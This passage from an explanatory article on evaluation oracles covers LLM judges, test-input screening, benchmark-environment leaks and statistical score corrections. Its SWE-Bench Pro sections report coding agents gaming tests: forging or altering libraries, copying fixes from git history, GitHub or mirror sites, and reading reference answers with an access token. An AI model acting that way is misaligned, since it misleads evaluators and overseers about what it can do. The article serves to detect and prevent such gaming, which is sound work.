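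The human audit used only one expert, so it cannot show how often another expert would have given a different answer. It included 100 questions from each of five systems, and agreement ranged from 93% to 97%. At that sample size, each figure is uncertain by about four or five percentage points, so the audit would miss a modest bias against one system.

*AMIGO* also uses a detector that rejects questions the rules forbid, such as questions about the colour of the dress. People checked 1,000 of its verdicts and agreed with 94.0%. Of the 60 disagreements, 51 were forbidden questions that the detector had allowed. Wang and Mahjoubfar report 86.1% precision and 97.2% recall for forbidden questions, but these figures fit the counts only if the two are swapped. With that correction, the detector caught about 316 of 367 forbidden questions and wrongly rejected 9 of 633 permitted ones. As an oracle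 for valid questions, it has a *τ* of 0.99 and an *f* of 0.14. The benchmark therefore understates how often models break the rules, and some models receive answers to questions that the detector should have rejected.

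## Screening what is fed to the oracle

An oracle that passes every check so far can still give worthless verdicts if its input is of a kind it was not built for or is damaged, like the earlier report that reached the judge without its last page. An evaluator can screen for such problems in this order:

1. The candidate is complete, and the grader can parse it.
2. Every test input is one that the task allows.
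3. The environment holds nothing that could distort the verdict.
4. The system could not have copied the reference.
5. If the oracle is a learned scorer, the candidate resembles those on which somebody has checked it.

The evaluator should record a failed screen separately from a rejection because a failed screen, unlike a rejection, may be evidence only about the evaluation and not about the system.

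### Complete and parseable candidates

A script can find most incomplete candidates. The software that runs a language model usually reports why an output ended, so the script can flag outputs that reached the limit on tokens (words or word fragments). It can also flag empty outputs, exact copies of the prompt and unusually short texts. To catch text cut after generation, it should compare what the judge received with what the system produced.

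A failed parse is the system's error if the task required a certain format and the system ignored it. If a person can read the answer but the parser can't, the error is in the grader. Reading a few dozen parsing failures from each system usually shows which it is.

### A language gap made by a token limit

In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) describes what happened when nobody ran these screens. The study used data collected in July 2026 to test whether three model judges could tell a factual answer from a false one in Turkish and English. The English pairs came from an existing benchmark. For the Turkish pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the start of an encyclopedia article and wrote both answers.

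One judge, GLM-5.2, chose correctly on about 64% of the Turkish pairs and 96% of the English ones. This 32-point gap looked like a weakness in Turkish, and further work seemed to confirm it:

- GLM had scored 54% in a first test with 50 pairs. With 500 pairs, the score was 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 68%.
- The other two judges scored 85% and 99% on the same pairs, which matched their general ability in Turkish.
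- Published reports on earlier GLM models suggested that their training had included little text outside Chinese and English.
- When Gemini wrote the Turkish pairs instead, GLM scored 100%, compared with 61% on a matched set of 200 pairs from DeepSeek. This seemed to show an interaction between the model that wrote the answers and the model that judged them.

The whole problem came from a five-token output limit. The code used the same function, with the same limit, to ask a judge for its verdict and to ask DeepSeek for an answer. Five tokens are enough for a verdict of "A" or "B", but they cut DeepSeek's answers to about two words. Gemini's answers went through different code that had no such limit.

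Ballı found the fault only by reading about 20 of the raw texts. Of the supposedly false answers, 81.0% were the beginning of a conversational opener such as "Of course", 12.2% were identical to the factual answer, and the remaining 6.8% were other useless fragments. When the two answers were identical, GLM could only have chosen correctly by luck.

After the fix, 98.8% of DeepSeek's false answers were valid, and GLM chose correctly on all 80 pairs in the new test. The corrected code changed the token limit and also told DeepSeek to leave out conversational openers, but the original five-token limit is enough to explain the damage. The size of the false effect is less certain because the paper defines its selection score as a judge's consistency when the options have different labels, then reports it as accuracy. On a separate measure of factual accuracy, GLM rose from 84.5% to 99%.

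More data could not have exposed the fault, because all the added pairs had it too. Changing the producer showed that the two sets of texts differed in some way, but the researcher attributed the difference to the models. A panel would have made the problem harder to notice, because a majority vote of the three judges was right on 96.2% of the damaged pairs.

The fault also distorted a real effect of formatting. When DeepSeek compared the same factual answer with and without a bullet point in front, it chose the bulleted version 43% of the time for Turkish answers of one or two words and 81% of the time for answers of 16 words or more. The truncated texts suggested a mild preference for plain text, while the longer ones suggest a strong preference for bullets. However, the longer answers all came from Gemini, so length alone may not explain the difference.

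### How many raw texts to read

Ballı recommends that the evaluator read 15 to 20 raw items in full from each combination of producer, language and prompt before calculating any score. The evaluator should also report each combination's average length, the share of generated answers identical to their source answers, and the share that are fragments or begin with a conversational opener. If more than about 10% of a combination's items are malformed, the evaluator should fix the pipeline or leave that combination out.

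If a share *q* of the items are faulty, the number that someone must read to see at least one with probability *C* is:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *q*)

The first four rows below use figures from the paper for *C* = 99%, and the last two extend the calculation.

| Share of items that are faulty | Items to read for a 99% chance of seeing one | Chance of seeing one in 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | over 99.9% |
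| 30% | 13 | 99.9% |
| 20% | 21 | 99% |
| 10% | 44 | 88% |
| 5% | 90 | 64% |
| 1% | 459 | 18% |

Reading twenty items is enough to detect a fault that ruins a whole batch, but not to reliably detect one that affects 5% of it, or to establish whether the rate of malformed items is above or below 10%. The formula holds only if the sample is random and the reader can recognise the fault, which for Turkish texts requires someone who reads Turkish. The judge can still be inaccurate on well-formed items, so the calibration set is still necessary. The study did not apply its own protocol to the English benchmark.

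Automatic checks would have caught this fault sooner. The average length of two words was a clear warning. The researcher noticed it before reading any texts, but thought it explained why a judge weak in Turkish would struggle. The results of a check on why each output ended would have been harder to explain away.

Ballı also argues that wrong answers are easier to check if a script makes them from correct ones. In a demonstration, a script replaced the first number in 30 of 50 Turkish sentences and deliberately left the other 20 unchanged. Comparing each sentence with its original identified all 20. But that comparison detects only unchanged text, so in the real case it would have flagged only the 12.2% of false answers that were copies. Script-made errors can also be unnatural, and they cover only the kinds of mistake someone thought to program.

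### Whether a test input is legal

When the oracle is a test suite, the test inputs need separate screening. Language models now write many tests, and a common shortcut is to run the model's input on one program known to work and store that program's output as the expected answer. This avoids relying on the model's guess about the output, but it doesn't check that the task allows the input.

Suppose a task is to find the largest number in a list that is guaranteed not to be empty. A model writes a test with an empty list. The reference program happens to return 0, so 0 becomes the expected answer. A second program crashes on the empty list, and a third returns −1. Both fail the test, although both are correct for every non-empty list.

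A stricter rule requires that several independently written, accepted programs run on the input without failing and give the same output. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, used this rule to check claims that tests improve when a system repeatedly modifies them. They took programming-contest tasks with real accepted and wrong submissions, and scored each set of tests by the share of wrong submissions it caught.

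In the main comparison, a model wrote up to three tests, and a script then added six altered versions of their inputs. The researchers selected the best tests using a single reference program. They then ran the other accepted programs and removed every test on which any program failed or disagreed, without replacing it. Filtering after selection let them measure how much of the original gain came from bad tests. If they had used the other programs during selection, they would have measured a different and better method.

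| Tasks and model | Gain from altered inputs, one reference | Gain after the panel's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Development tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Development tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | 13.4 points | −1.5 points |
| External tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.6 points | 2.1 points |
| External tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | 12.6 points | 2.2 points |

Using a single accepted program as the reference had inflated the gain by 9.5 to 14.9 points. Adding one more removed most of the inflation, leaving apparent gains of 3.6 to 4.3 points, so even a small panel is worth having. The audit also reversed the choice of method. Asking the model three separate times produced the same number of candidate tests as altering the inputs, but caught 6.0 to 18.8 percentage points more of the wrong submissions.

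Running a program was still better than trusting the model's own expected outputs. On the external tasks, when three accepted programs agreed on the answer to an input, the two models' expected outputs matched that answer only 27.8% and 50.1% of the time.

Two doctoral students in software engineering reviewed 300 of the 1,110 inputs the panel removed, without knowing where the inputs came from. After weighting the sample, Liang and colleagues estimate that both reviewers would judge 94.4% of the removed inputs invalid and 3.6% valid. Disagreement among accepted programs is therefore strong evidence that an input is invalid, but not proof, because one of the programs may have a bug that only a difficult valid input exposes.

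This makes the screen uneven. The reviewers judged 27.9% of the removed inputs that came from asking the model repeatedly to be valid, compared with 2.4% of those that came from altering inputs. The first figure rests on only 50 inputs, but if it is roughly right, the panel discarded more valid inputs from repeated asking, which won anyway.

The reviewers saw only removed inputs, so the study does not measure how many illegal inputs the panel let through. Several programs can process an illegal input the same way, as most sorting programs would if the limit was 100 numbers and the test supplied 101. When a task has precise limits, a short program that checks them uses fewer resources than a panel and catches this kind of error.

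### A clean environment

Leftovers in the environment can make a grader pass a wrong answer or fail a right one. The grader can leave them there, as tau-bench's did, and so can the agent. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests in the same container (an isolated copy of a computer system) that the agent had just used. The grader restored only the test files, so a scripted agent that replaced the Python program with one that prints "PASSED" got full marks without fixing anything.

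Real agents did something similar on a smaller scale. When they could not download a software library, Gemini, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling sometimes forged one or altered the stored copies of existing libraries. The forgeries were outside the patch, so reading the patch would not have revealed them. All of these patches passed in the agent's container and failed in a new one.

Leftovers also caused false rejections. In 44 runs, the grader could not install its hidden tests because the agent had edited a file that the tests also changed. In another case, old compiled files made the grader test the original code instead of the agent's. The new version saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the environment and runs the tests there. This does not catch a forgery inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues also search patches for signs of one, such as a large new folder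 that imitates an outside library.

### Answers recovered from the commit history

A clean environment can still contain the answer. Most software projects track changes with git, which keeps every version of the code in a folder named `.git`. Each SWE-Bench Pro task starts from the version just before a known fix. In the original task images, the folder also held later versions, so an agent could list them, find the fix and copy it. The copied patch correctly passes the tests because it works, but the pass is not evidence that the agent can write one.

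Users reported the leak on the benchmarks' issue trackers, first for SWE-bench in 2025 and later for SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues, whose team includes a developer of the original SWE-Bench Pro, confirm the leak and describe a second route. A frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of these tasks. The other 114 are about 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

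The most detailed count of copying comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor had a model read all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's SWE-Bench Pro runs without being told which had passed. It classified 57% of the runs as having found the fix on the web and 9% as having taken it from the git history. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

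Counting those successes as failures would cut the score from 87.1% to about 32%. But when the company removed the history and restricted the network, Opus scored 73.0%, so it could evidently solve many of the tasks on which it had copied. The 73.0% is therefore a much better estimate of its ability than the 32%, although restricting the network may also have blocked legitimate help. Jain does not report checking the auditing model against human labels.

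Other teams measured the effect of removing only the history. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) used SWE-Bench Pro, and *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) used SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

| Source | Benchmark | Removed | Model | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | SWE-Bench Pro | History and most web access | Composer 2.5 | 20.7 |
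| Jain | SWE-Bench Pro | History and most web access | Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.1 |
| Jain | SWE-Bench Pro | History and most web access | Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1 |
| *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* | SWE-Bench Pro | History | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.9 |
| *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* | SWE-Bench Pro | History | GPT-5.4 | 3.3 |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | SWE-bench Multilingual | History | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.0 |
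| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | SWE-bench Multilingual | History | Kimi 2.6 | 5.0 |

The error differs between models and can reverse their ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, led Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points with open access and trailed by 4.5 points without it.

An evaluator also cannot repair old scores by subtracting a standard amount for each model. Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points in one study and less than one point in another that removed more. Jain found that the amount of copying depends on the prompt. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that an instruction to inspect the git history raised the scores of two Qwen models by 17% and 21% over their scores without the leaked history.

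Before trusting a sealed environment, the evaluator can adapt that experiment as a control by telling an agent to look for the existing fix. If the agent finds it, or scores higher than an agent without the instruction, some route to the fix is still open.

Agents can usually reach the answer by several routes. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* warns that blocking access to only the web or only the repository's history is not enough. The agents in *Maco-RL* (2026) copied code from build folders and duplicate source directories, and its researchers also removed installed copies of the project. During the development of *SlackBench* (2026), the researchers gave agents an access token, and a few used it to open the benchmark's own repository and read the reference answers.

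Deleting the history is safer than hiding it, and allowing only a few network addresses is safer than blocking a few. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes moving the history to a hidden folder in the container and blocking five GitHub addresses. A thorough agent might still find that folder, and the block would not have stopped the agent in Cursor's audit that found the hidden tests and reference patch on a mirror site. Dan and colleagues let the agent reach only the model that runs it. Even this does not stop a model from reproducing a fix from its training data.

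Logs can reveal copying after the fact. In one run described in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the later fix in the history and reproduced it, including the explanatory comment. A scanning model and a human reviewer gave the run the same grade for this flaw. A sudden improvement on only one benchmark is another warning sign. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how a model in training gained about 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend but not on other benchmarks. This led the company to the fault in the task images.

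### Candidates outside a learned scorer's range

A learned scorer is reliable only on candidates similar to those it has been checked on, and a search for high scores tends to leave that range. In protein design, for example, a laboratory measures how well a few thousand variants of a protein work and trains a model to predict the result from the sequence. A search program then looks through far more sequences for the highest prediction. The model's errors grow as sequences become less like the measured ones, and the search favours sequences whose errors are large and positive.

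Suppose 2,000 sequences all work equally well, but 1,000 are close to the measured ones and 1,000 are far from them. The model's errors average zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.5 among the close sequences and 2 among the distant ones. The largest of 1,000 independent normal errors is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so the highest-scoring close sequence will look about 1.6 units better than it is, and the highest-scoring distant one about 6.5 units better. The search will almost always choose a distant sequence, although it works no better than the others. The winner's curse is worse here because the search can pick from the group with larger errors.

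Researchers had recognised the problem by 2019, when David Brookes, Hahnbeom Park and Jennifer Listgarten proposed a protein-design method that keeps the search near sequences resembling the training data. That same year, Philipp Renz and colleagues tested for the effect in molecule design. They optimised molecules against one model and scored the results with two others, one trained on the same data from a different random start and one trained on separate data. The first model's scores rose above those of the other two.

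In 2022, Maxime Langevin and colleagues disputed that the search was to blame. They found that the models already disagreed about molecules in the original data, and that when the models were better built, the optimised molecules also scored well on the control models. A gap between two scorers may therefore mean that the scorer used in the search was poor from the start, so an evaluator should measure how much the two disagree on ordinary candidates before blaming optimisation.

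To find candidates outside the scorer's range, the evaluator can measure each one's distance from its nearest neighbour in the calibration set, using a similarity measure suited to the material. If that distance exceeds the nearest-neighbour distances of, say, 95% of the calibration items, the candidate should go to a laboratory test or a human reviewer. It should not be rejected automatically, because a real improvement may also look unlike anything in the calibration set. The evaluator should also send a random sample of top-scoring candidates for the same checks, since a candidate can be close to the calibration set by one measure of similarity and still be of a kind the scorer has never learned.

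### How exclusions can bias a comparison

All of these screens leave some candidates without a verdict, and how those candidates are treated can decide which system wins. Suppose systems A and B each produce 1,000 outputs. The oracle accepts 630 of A's, and another 100 are truncated. It accepts 660 of B's, and none are truncated.

| Treatment of truncated outputs | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
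| Count as failures | 630/1,000 = 63% | 66% | B |
| Drop | 630/900 = 70% | 66% | A |
| Count as passes | 730/1,000 = 73% | 66% | A |

Dropping the truncated outputs amounts to assuming that 70% of them would have passed, like the rest. That figure is probably too high if long answers are more likely to be truncated and hard tasks need longer answers. A would match B if 30 of the 100 truncated outputs passed.

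The evaluator can avoid the assumption by reporting a range. Chen describes a method from Gao and Zhou (2026), who check whether the stored record of each run supports its score. If *P* of *N* runs have evidence of a pass and *U* are unknown, the score lies between:

*P*/*N* and (*P* + *U*)/*N*

For A, this gives a range of 63% to 73%. B's 66% is inside that range, so the data do not show which system is better. The range accounts only for missing verdicts and is valid only if all the others are correct.

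Comparing both systems on the 900 tasks that A completed is fairer than dropping only A's truncated outputs, but the result applies only to tasks that A can finish. The ranking also depends on how many of the 100 excluded tasks B passed. If B passed 20 of them, it would score 640/900, or 71%, on the remaining tasks and lead A by a point. If it passed 40, it would score 69% and trail by a point.

The best way to treat truncated outputs depends on what cut them off. If A ran past a limit that its users would also face, the truncated outputs are real failures. If the evaluator's setting cut them off, the evaluator should fix the setting and run those tasks again. Rerunning only the failures would favour A, because a second chance would raise its pass rate to 75% on a task it normally passes half the time. In one comparison of agent software, Dan and colleagues reran timed-out attempts that had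 not passed. They applied the same rule to every combination they tested, but combinations that timed out more often still got more second chances.

The rule for scoring runs that time out can matter a lot. In the researchers' main results, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit on 78 of 642 tasks. They graded whatever patch existed at that moment, and 65 of the 78 passed, for an overall score of 94.9%. Dropping the 78 runs would have raised the score to about 96.5%, and counting them all as failures would have lowered it to about 84.7%. The lower score is below the published score of every other system in the comparison, though some of those scores might also drop under the same rule.

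The evaluator should set the exclusion rules before seeing any scores. The rules should state what counts as truncated, invalid or copied output, whether to count such a run as a failure, repeat it or record it as unknown, and how many reruns are allowed. Anyone who applies the rules by hand should not know which system produced the output or whether it passed. The evaluator should publish the number of exclusions for each system and reason, since 100 exclusions for one system and none for another is itself a warning sign. If a new fault turns up after the scores are known, the evaluator can add a rule for it but should report the results with and without that rule.

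## Correcting scores and deciding whether a result stands

Some oracle error usually remains after all these checks, but an evaluator who has measured *τ* and *f* can correct a score for it. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The same arithmetic works for a pass rate.

### Working back from the pass rate

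If *p* is a system's true accuracy, its expected pass rate *s* is:

*s* = *pτ* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + (*τ* − *f*)*p*

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true accuracy = (*s* − *f*) / (*τ* − *f*)

Suppose the oracle accepts 540 of a system's 1,000 candidates. On the calibration set, it accepts 180 of 200 correct candidates and 10 of 200 wrong ones, so *τ* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.05. The corrected score is 0.49/0.85, or 57.6%. The uncorrected 54.0% is too low because the oracle wrongly rejects about 58 of the 1,000 candidates and wrongly accepts only about 21.

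The oracle's two kinds of mistake cancel when the system's true accuracy is *f*/(*f* + 1 − *τ*), which is one third here. For a system with lower accuracy, the raw score would be too high instead of too low.

The corrected score has a 95% margin of ±4.8 points, compared with ±3.1 for the raw one. The raw interval, 50.9% to 57.1%, accounts for chance variation in the candidates the system produced but not for the oracle's mistakes, and it doesn't contain the corrected estimate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated a judge with *τ* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30 at 21 levels of true accuracy, 10,000 times each. Their corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The raw intervals almost never did, except near the accuracy at which the errors cancel. Their method also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to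 each count, which helps when samples are small. In the example above, this moves the interval only slightly, from 52.8–62.5% to 52.9–62.7%.

A correction can also make an estimate worse. If the true accuracy is close to one third, the raw score from this oracle is nearly unbiased, and correcting it only adds noise. The evaluator can't know this in advance, but the possibility is a reason to publish the raw score as well.

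### How many labels the correction needs

The margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. With *n* judged candidates and a calibration set of *m*<sub>c</sub> correct and *m*<sub>w</sub> wrong ones, the variance is approximately:

[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *p*²*τ*(1 − *τ*)/*m*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*<sub>w</sub>] / (*τ* − *f*)²

The three terms in the brackets come from the limited number of judged candidates, uncertainty about *τ* and uncertainty about *f*. In the example they contribute 56%, 34% and 10% of the total. Judging more candidates shrinks only the first term, so even an unlimited number would leave a margin of ±3.2 points. An unlimited calibration set would leave ±3.6 points.

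An evaluator can use the formula to plan the calibration set. This table gives the number of labels needed in the example for three margins, with half the labels on correct candidates and half on wrong ones:

| Candidates judged | ±5 points | ±4 points | ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 350 | 1,460 | impossible |
| 2,000 | 220 | 430 | 1,710 |
| 5,000 | 180 | 310 | 640 |

Verdicts are usually much cheaper than human labels, so it makes sense to judge more candidates before paying for more labels. Lee and colleagues also suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then dividing the rest according to the error rates in that pilot. Here the best division puts about 260 of 400 labels on correct candidates, which lowers the margin only slightly, from 4.84 to 4.75 points. The division would matter more if one error rate were much higher than the other, or one kind of candidate much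 more common.

The denominator, *τ* − *f*, matters far more. It is called Youden's *J*, and the correction multiplies every error in the pass rate by 1/*J*. With *τ* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.5, *J* is 0.2, so a three-point error in the pass rate becomes a 15-point error in the corrected score. This oracle's expected pass rate is 50% for a system that is always wrong and 70% for one that is always right, so the full range of accuracy corresponds to only 20 points of pass rate. If chance brings the observed rate down to 48%, the corrected accuracy is −10%.

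### Combining verdicts with human labels

Instead of using the 400 labels for calibration, the evaluator could have labelled 400 randomly chosen candidates from the system and reported the share that were correct. The margin would also have been ±4.8 points, so the thousand verdicts did not make the estimate more precise.

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the labels alone, assuming unlimited verdicts. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong candidates, it must be right at least 85% of the time, and even then it helps only for systems whose accuracy is near 50%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

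Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels more efficiently. It subtracts the oracle's pass rate on the labelled candidates from the share that are actually correct, then adds the difference to the pass rate on the rest, without estimating *τ* and *f*. Suppose people label 400 random candidates and find 236 correct (59%), while the oracle accepts 220 of the 400 (55%). The oracle's pass rate is four points too low on this sample, so PPI corrects its 54% pass rate on the other 1,000 candidates to 58%.

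A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much weight to give the verdicts:

estimate = labelled accuracy + *λ*(pass rate on unlabelled candidates − pass rate on labelled ones)

Ordinary PPI sets the weight *λ* to 1, and using the labels alone is equivalent to setting it to 0. The best weight here is about 0.6, which gives 58.4%. The best weight falls as *J* falls, reaching zero when the oracle is useless.

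The next table applies the variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to a system with a true accuracy of 57.6%. Each case has 400 random labels and 1,000 further verdicts.

| Method | Margin with *τ* = 0.90, *f* = 0.05 | Margin with *τ* = 0.70, *f* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.8 | ±4.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.8 | ±28 |
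| PPI | ±4.1 | ±6.8 |
| PPI++ | ±3.4 | ±4.8 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance than PPI++ when verdicts are pass or fail. Maximum likelihood, which estimates *p*, *τ* and *f* together from all the data, does as well as PPI++. In their simulations with 2,000 candidates, of which 1% to 10% had labels, the PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the PPI intervals. With a judge that was right 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

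They also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with human labels for 10% of the votes. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. But 10% of these votes is only 41 to 49 labels, and by the usual formula, those labels alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. Using the judges, whose *J* was between 0.14 and 0.46, therefore did not narrow the intervals.

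PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen because it makes a stronger assumption, that the labelled candidates are a random sample of the ones the evaluator is scoring, with the same share of correct answers. Rogan–Gladen needs only *τ* and *f* to be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues held a system's accuracy at 50% and varied the accuracy in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. PPI became biased whenever the two accuracies differed, but Rogan–Gladen did not. Rogan–Gladen is therefore better for an old calibration set or one with wrong candidates deliberately added. For a new evaluation of one system, it is better to label a random sample of its output and use PPI++.

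### Limiting the error rates to a plausible range

With only a few dozen labels, maximum likelihood can settle on implausible values of *τ* and *f*. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits both rates to a range while estimating the accuracy. By default, the range is the 75% credible interval computed from the labelled candidates. For example, if the judge accepts 18 of 20 correct candidates, *τ* has to be between about 0.78 and 0.94. The range narrows with more labels.

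The method reduces variance but introduces some bias. Shen and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which the evaluator fixes *τ* and *f* at slightly wrong values. As data accumulate, the bias remains but the advantage in variance shrinks, so the unconstrained method eventually becomes more accurate. When most candidates are correct, an error in *τ* does more harm than an equal error in *f*, because *τ* applies to most of the verdicts.

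On a set of toxic comments and a set of possibly unsafe model responses, the constrained method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A second version, which groups candidates by the judge's confidence and estimates the rates separately in each group, lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, mostly when labels were scarce. A 30% reduction in mean squared error lowers the typical error by only about 16%. The analysis also doesn't cover the method as people would use it, because the ranges come from the same labels that the estimate uses. I expect separate estimates for easy and hard candidates to matter more than the limits.

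### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

Latent-class models estimate the error rates when nobody knows which candidates are correct. In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to do this with two imperfect medical tests. The equivalent here is two oracles that judge the same candidates from two groups with different base rates, such as easy and hard tasks. Each group yields three independent proportions: how often both oracles accept, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does. The two groups therefore give six proportions for six unknowns, which are the two base rates and a *τ* and an *f* for each oracle. The equations can be solved once the evaluator assumes that both oracles do better than chance.

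The method makes two further assumptions that are doubtful for model judges. The first is that the oracles err independently on candidates of the same true status, but real judges tend to make the same mistakes. The second is that each oracle has the same *τ* and *f* in both groups, but judges often do worse on hard questions. *A Tale of Two Error Categories (2026)* describes a related model that infers each judge's rates from the verdicts of several judges. It makes no initial assumption about a model judge's rates but assumes that a human judge's are probably good. If most of the judges made the same mistake, this model would still treat their verdict as correct.

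Asking one judge the same question many times is an even weaker substitute for labels. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of the candidates on all ten attempts and rejects the rest on all ten. A simple latent-class model treats this consistency as a sign of accuracy, so it estimates that 60% of the candidates are correct and that the judge never errs. But a judge with *τ* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 that always repeats its first answer would produce the same data when only half the candidates are correct.

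Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found this failure in practice. They collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open models, ten per candidate, and compared the estimates with human labels that the latent-class model had not used. On the balanced half of their data, ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The simple model's 95% interval for *f* excluded the value from the human labels in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. The model also underestimated the total error, (1 − *τ*) + *f*, every time, by a median of 0.31.

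Their improved model, the beta-binomial, estimates how strongly repeated verdicts are correlated and generally needs at least five verdicts per candidate. Its intervals contained the correct *f* in 31 of the 35 combinations where *τ* was greater than *f*. However, the intervals for *f* on the balanced data averaged 0.53 wide, more than half of the possible range. In simulations with a correlation of 0.90, which is within the range of the real judges, even this model underestimated a true total error of 0.25 by about 0.19.

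How well it estimated the true share of correct candidates depended mostly on *J*:

| *J* | Average error in the estimated share of correct candidates |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 33.5 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12.0 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 4.6 points |
| Above 0.8 | 2.7 points |

An evaluator without labels doesn't know *J*, and so can't tell which row applies. With *J* near 0.16, labelling 5% of the candidates cut the average error from 28.6 points to 3.0. This result overstates the benefit, because Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled candidates to have nearly the same share of correct answers as the whole set, which a real evaluator couldn't do. Still, a small random sample of labels is more useful than more verdicts from the same judge.

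Reliability statistics can't replace labels either. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) calculated KR-20, a statistic that measures how consistently a set of test items ranks the people who take it. KR-20 was almost the same for a judge's verdicts (0.5223) as for error-free ones (0.5231). In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only the design of the test items moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A low value may therefore come from the items, and a high one doesn't show that the judge is right.

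### When oracle errors change a ranking

Equal error rates shrink the gap between two systems but keep their order, whereas differential error can reverse it. Suppose *τ* is 0.9 for both systems, but the oracle accepts 5% of system A's wrong answers and 25% of B's, perhaps because B writes more persuasively:

| | True accuracy | *f* | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 0.05 | 56% |
| System B | 55% | 0.25 | 61% |

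A is five points better and appears five points worse.

Many benchmark papers report that correcting errors hardly changes the ranking. For instance, the order of the models remained similar after Epoch repaired FrontierMath. *Hard or Mislabeled? (2026)* re-marked part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, and accepted additional correct labels. The best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, but the rank correlation between the old and new orders (Kendall's tau) was 0.90. *BigO(Bench) (2025)* gives a reason for this stability. Every model is marked against the same wrong answers, so much of their effect cancels in the difference between two models' scores. In its test with 15% of the labels corrupted, treating the errors as independent across models overstated the uncertainty in that difference by a factor of two to three.

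A high rank correlation can hide changes that matter. A Kendall's tau of 0.90 means that about 5% of pairs swap places, or roughly 260 of the 5,253 pairs among 103 models. Most pairs are far apart and unlikely to swap under any correction, so tau can stay high even when the order changes among the few models at the top, which are usually the ones people want to choose between.

In other cases, correcting a benchmark did change how models ranked. *RePOPE (2025)* corrected the labels of POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in an image. Some of the top models on POPE's main measure, including InternVL2.5-8B, fell to the bottom. The label errors were unevenly spread between images with and without the object, so the effect of correcting them depended on how readily a model answered yes. *BenchMarker (2026)* removed flawed multiple-choice questions from 12 benchmarks and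 compared ten models. Removing contaminated questions, or ones that models could answer by a shortcut, left the ranking unchanged. Removing badly written questions moved models by up to two places, more than removing the same number at random. In the tau-bench audit, correcting the grader moved the leading agent to third.

A ranking that stays stable under simulated judge errors may still be wrong. *XL-SafetyBench (2026)* randomly reversed its judge's labels in 1,000 simulations and found that the model rankings stayed stable, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. Random reversals are the kind of error least likely to change a ranking, and the paper notes that the test does not rule out systematic bias.

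A useful check is to calculate how much differential error would overturn a given lead. If two systems are both about 60% accurate and have the same *τ*, a difference of 12.5 points in *f* creates a false gap of five points, because *f* applies only to the 40% of candidates that are wrong. With answer keys, correcting one question can change the gap between two systems by at most two questions, which happens when one system loses a point and the other gains one. If 3% of the keys are wrong, correcting them therefore can't overturn a lead of more than six points, though the lead could still be due to chance.

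### Why two systems need separate calibration

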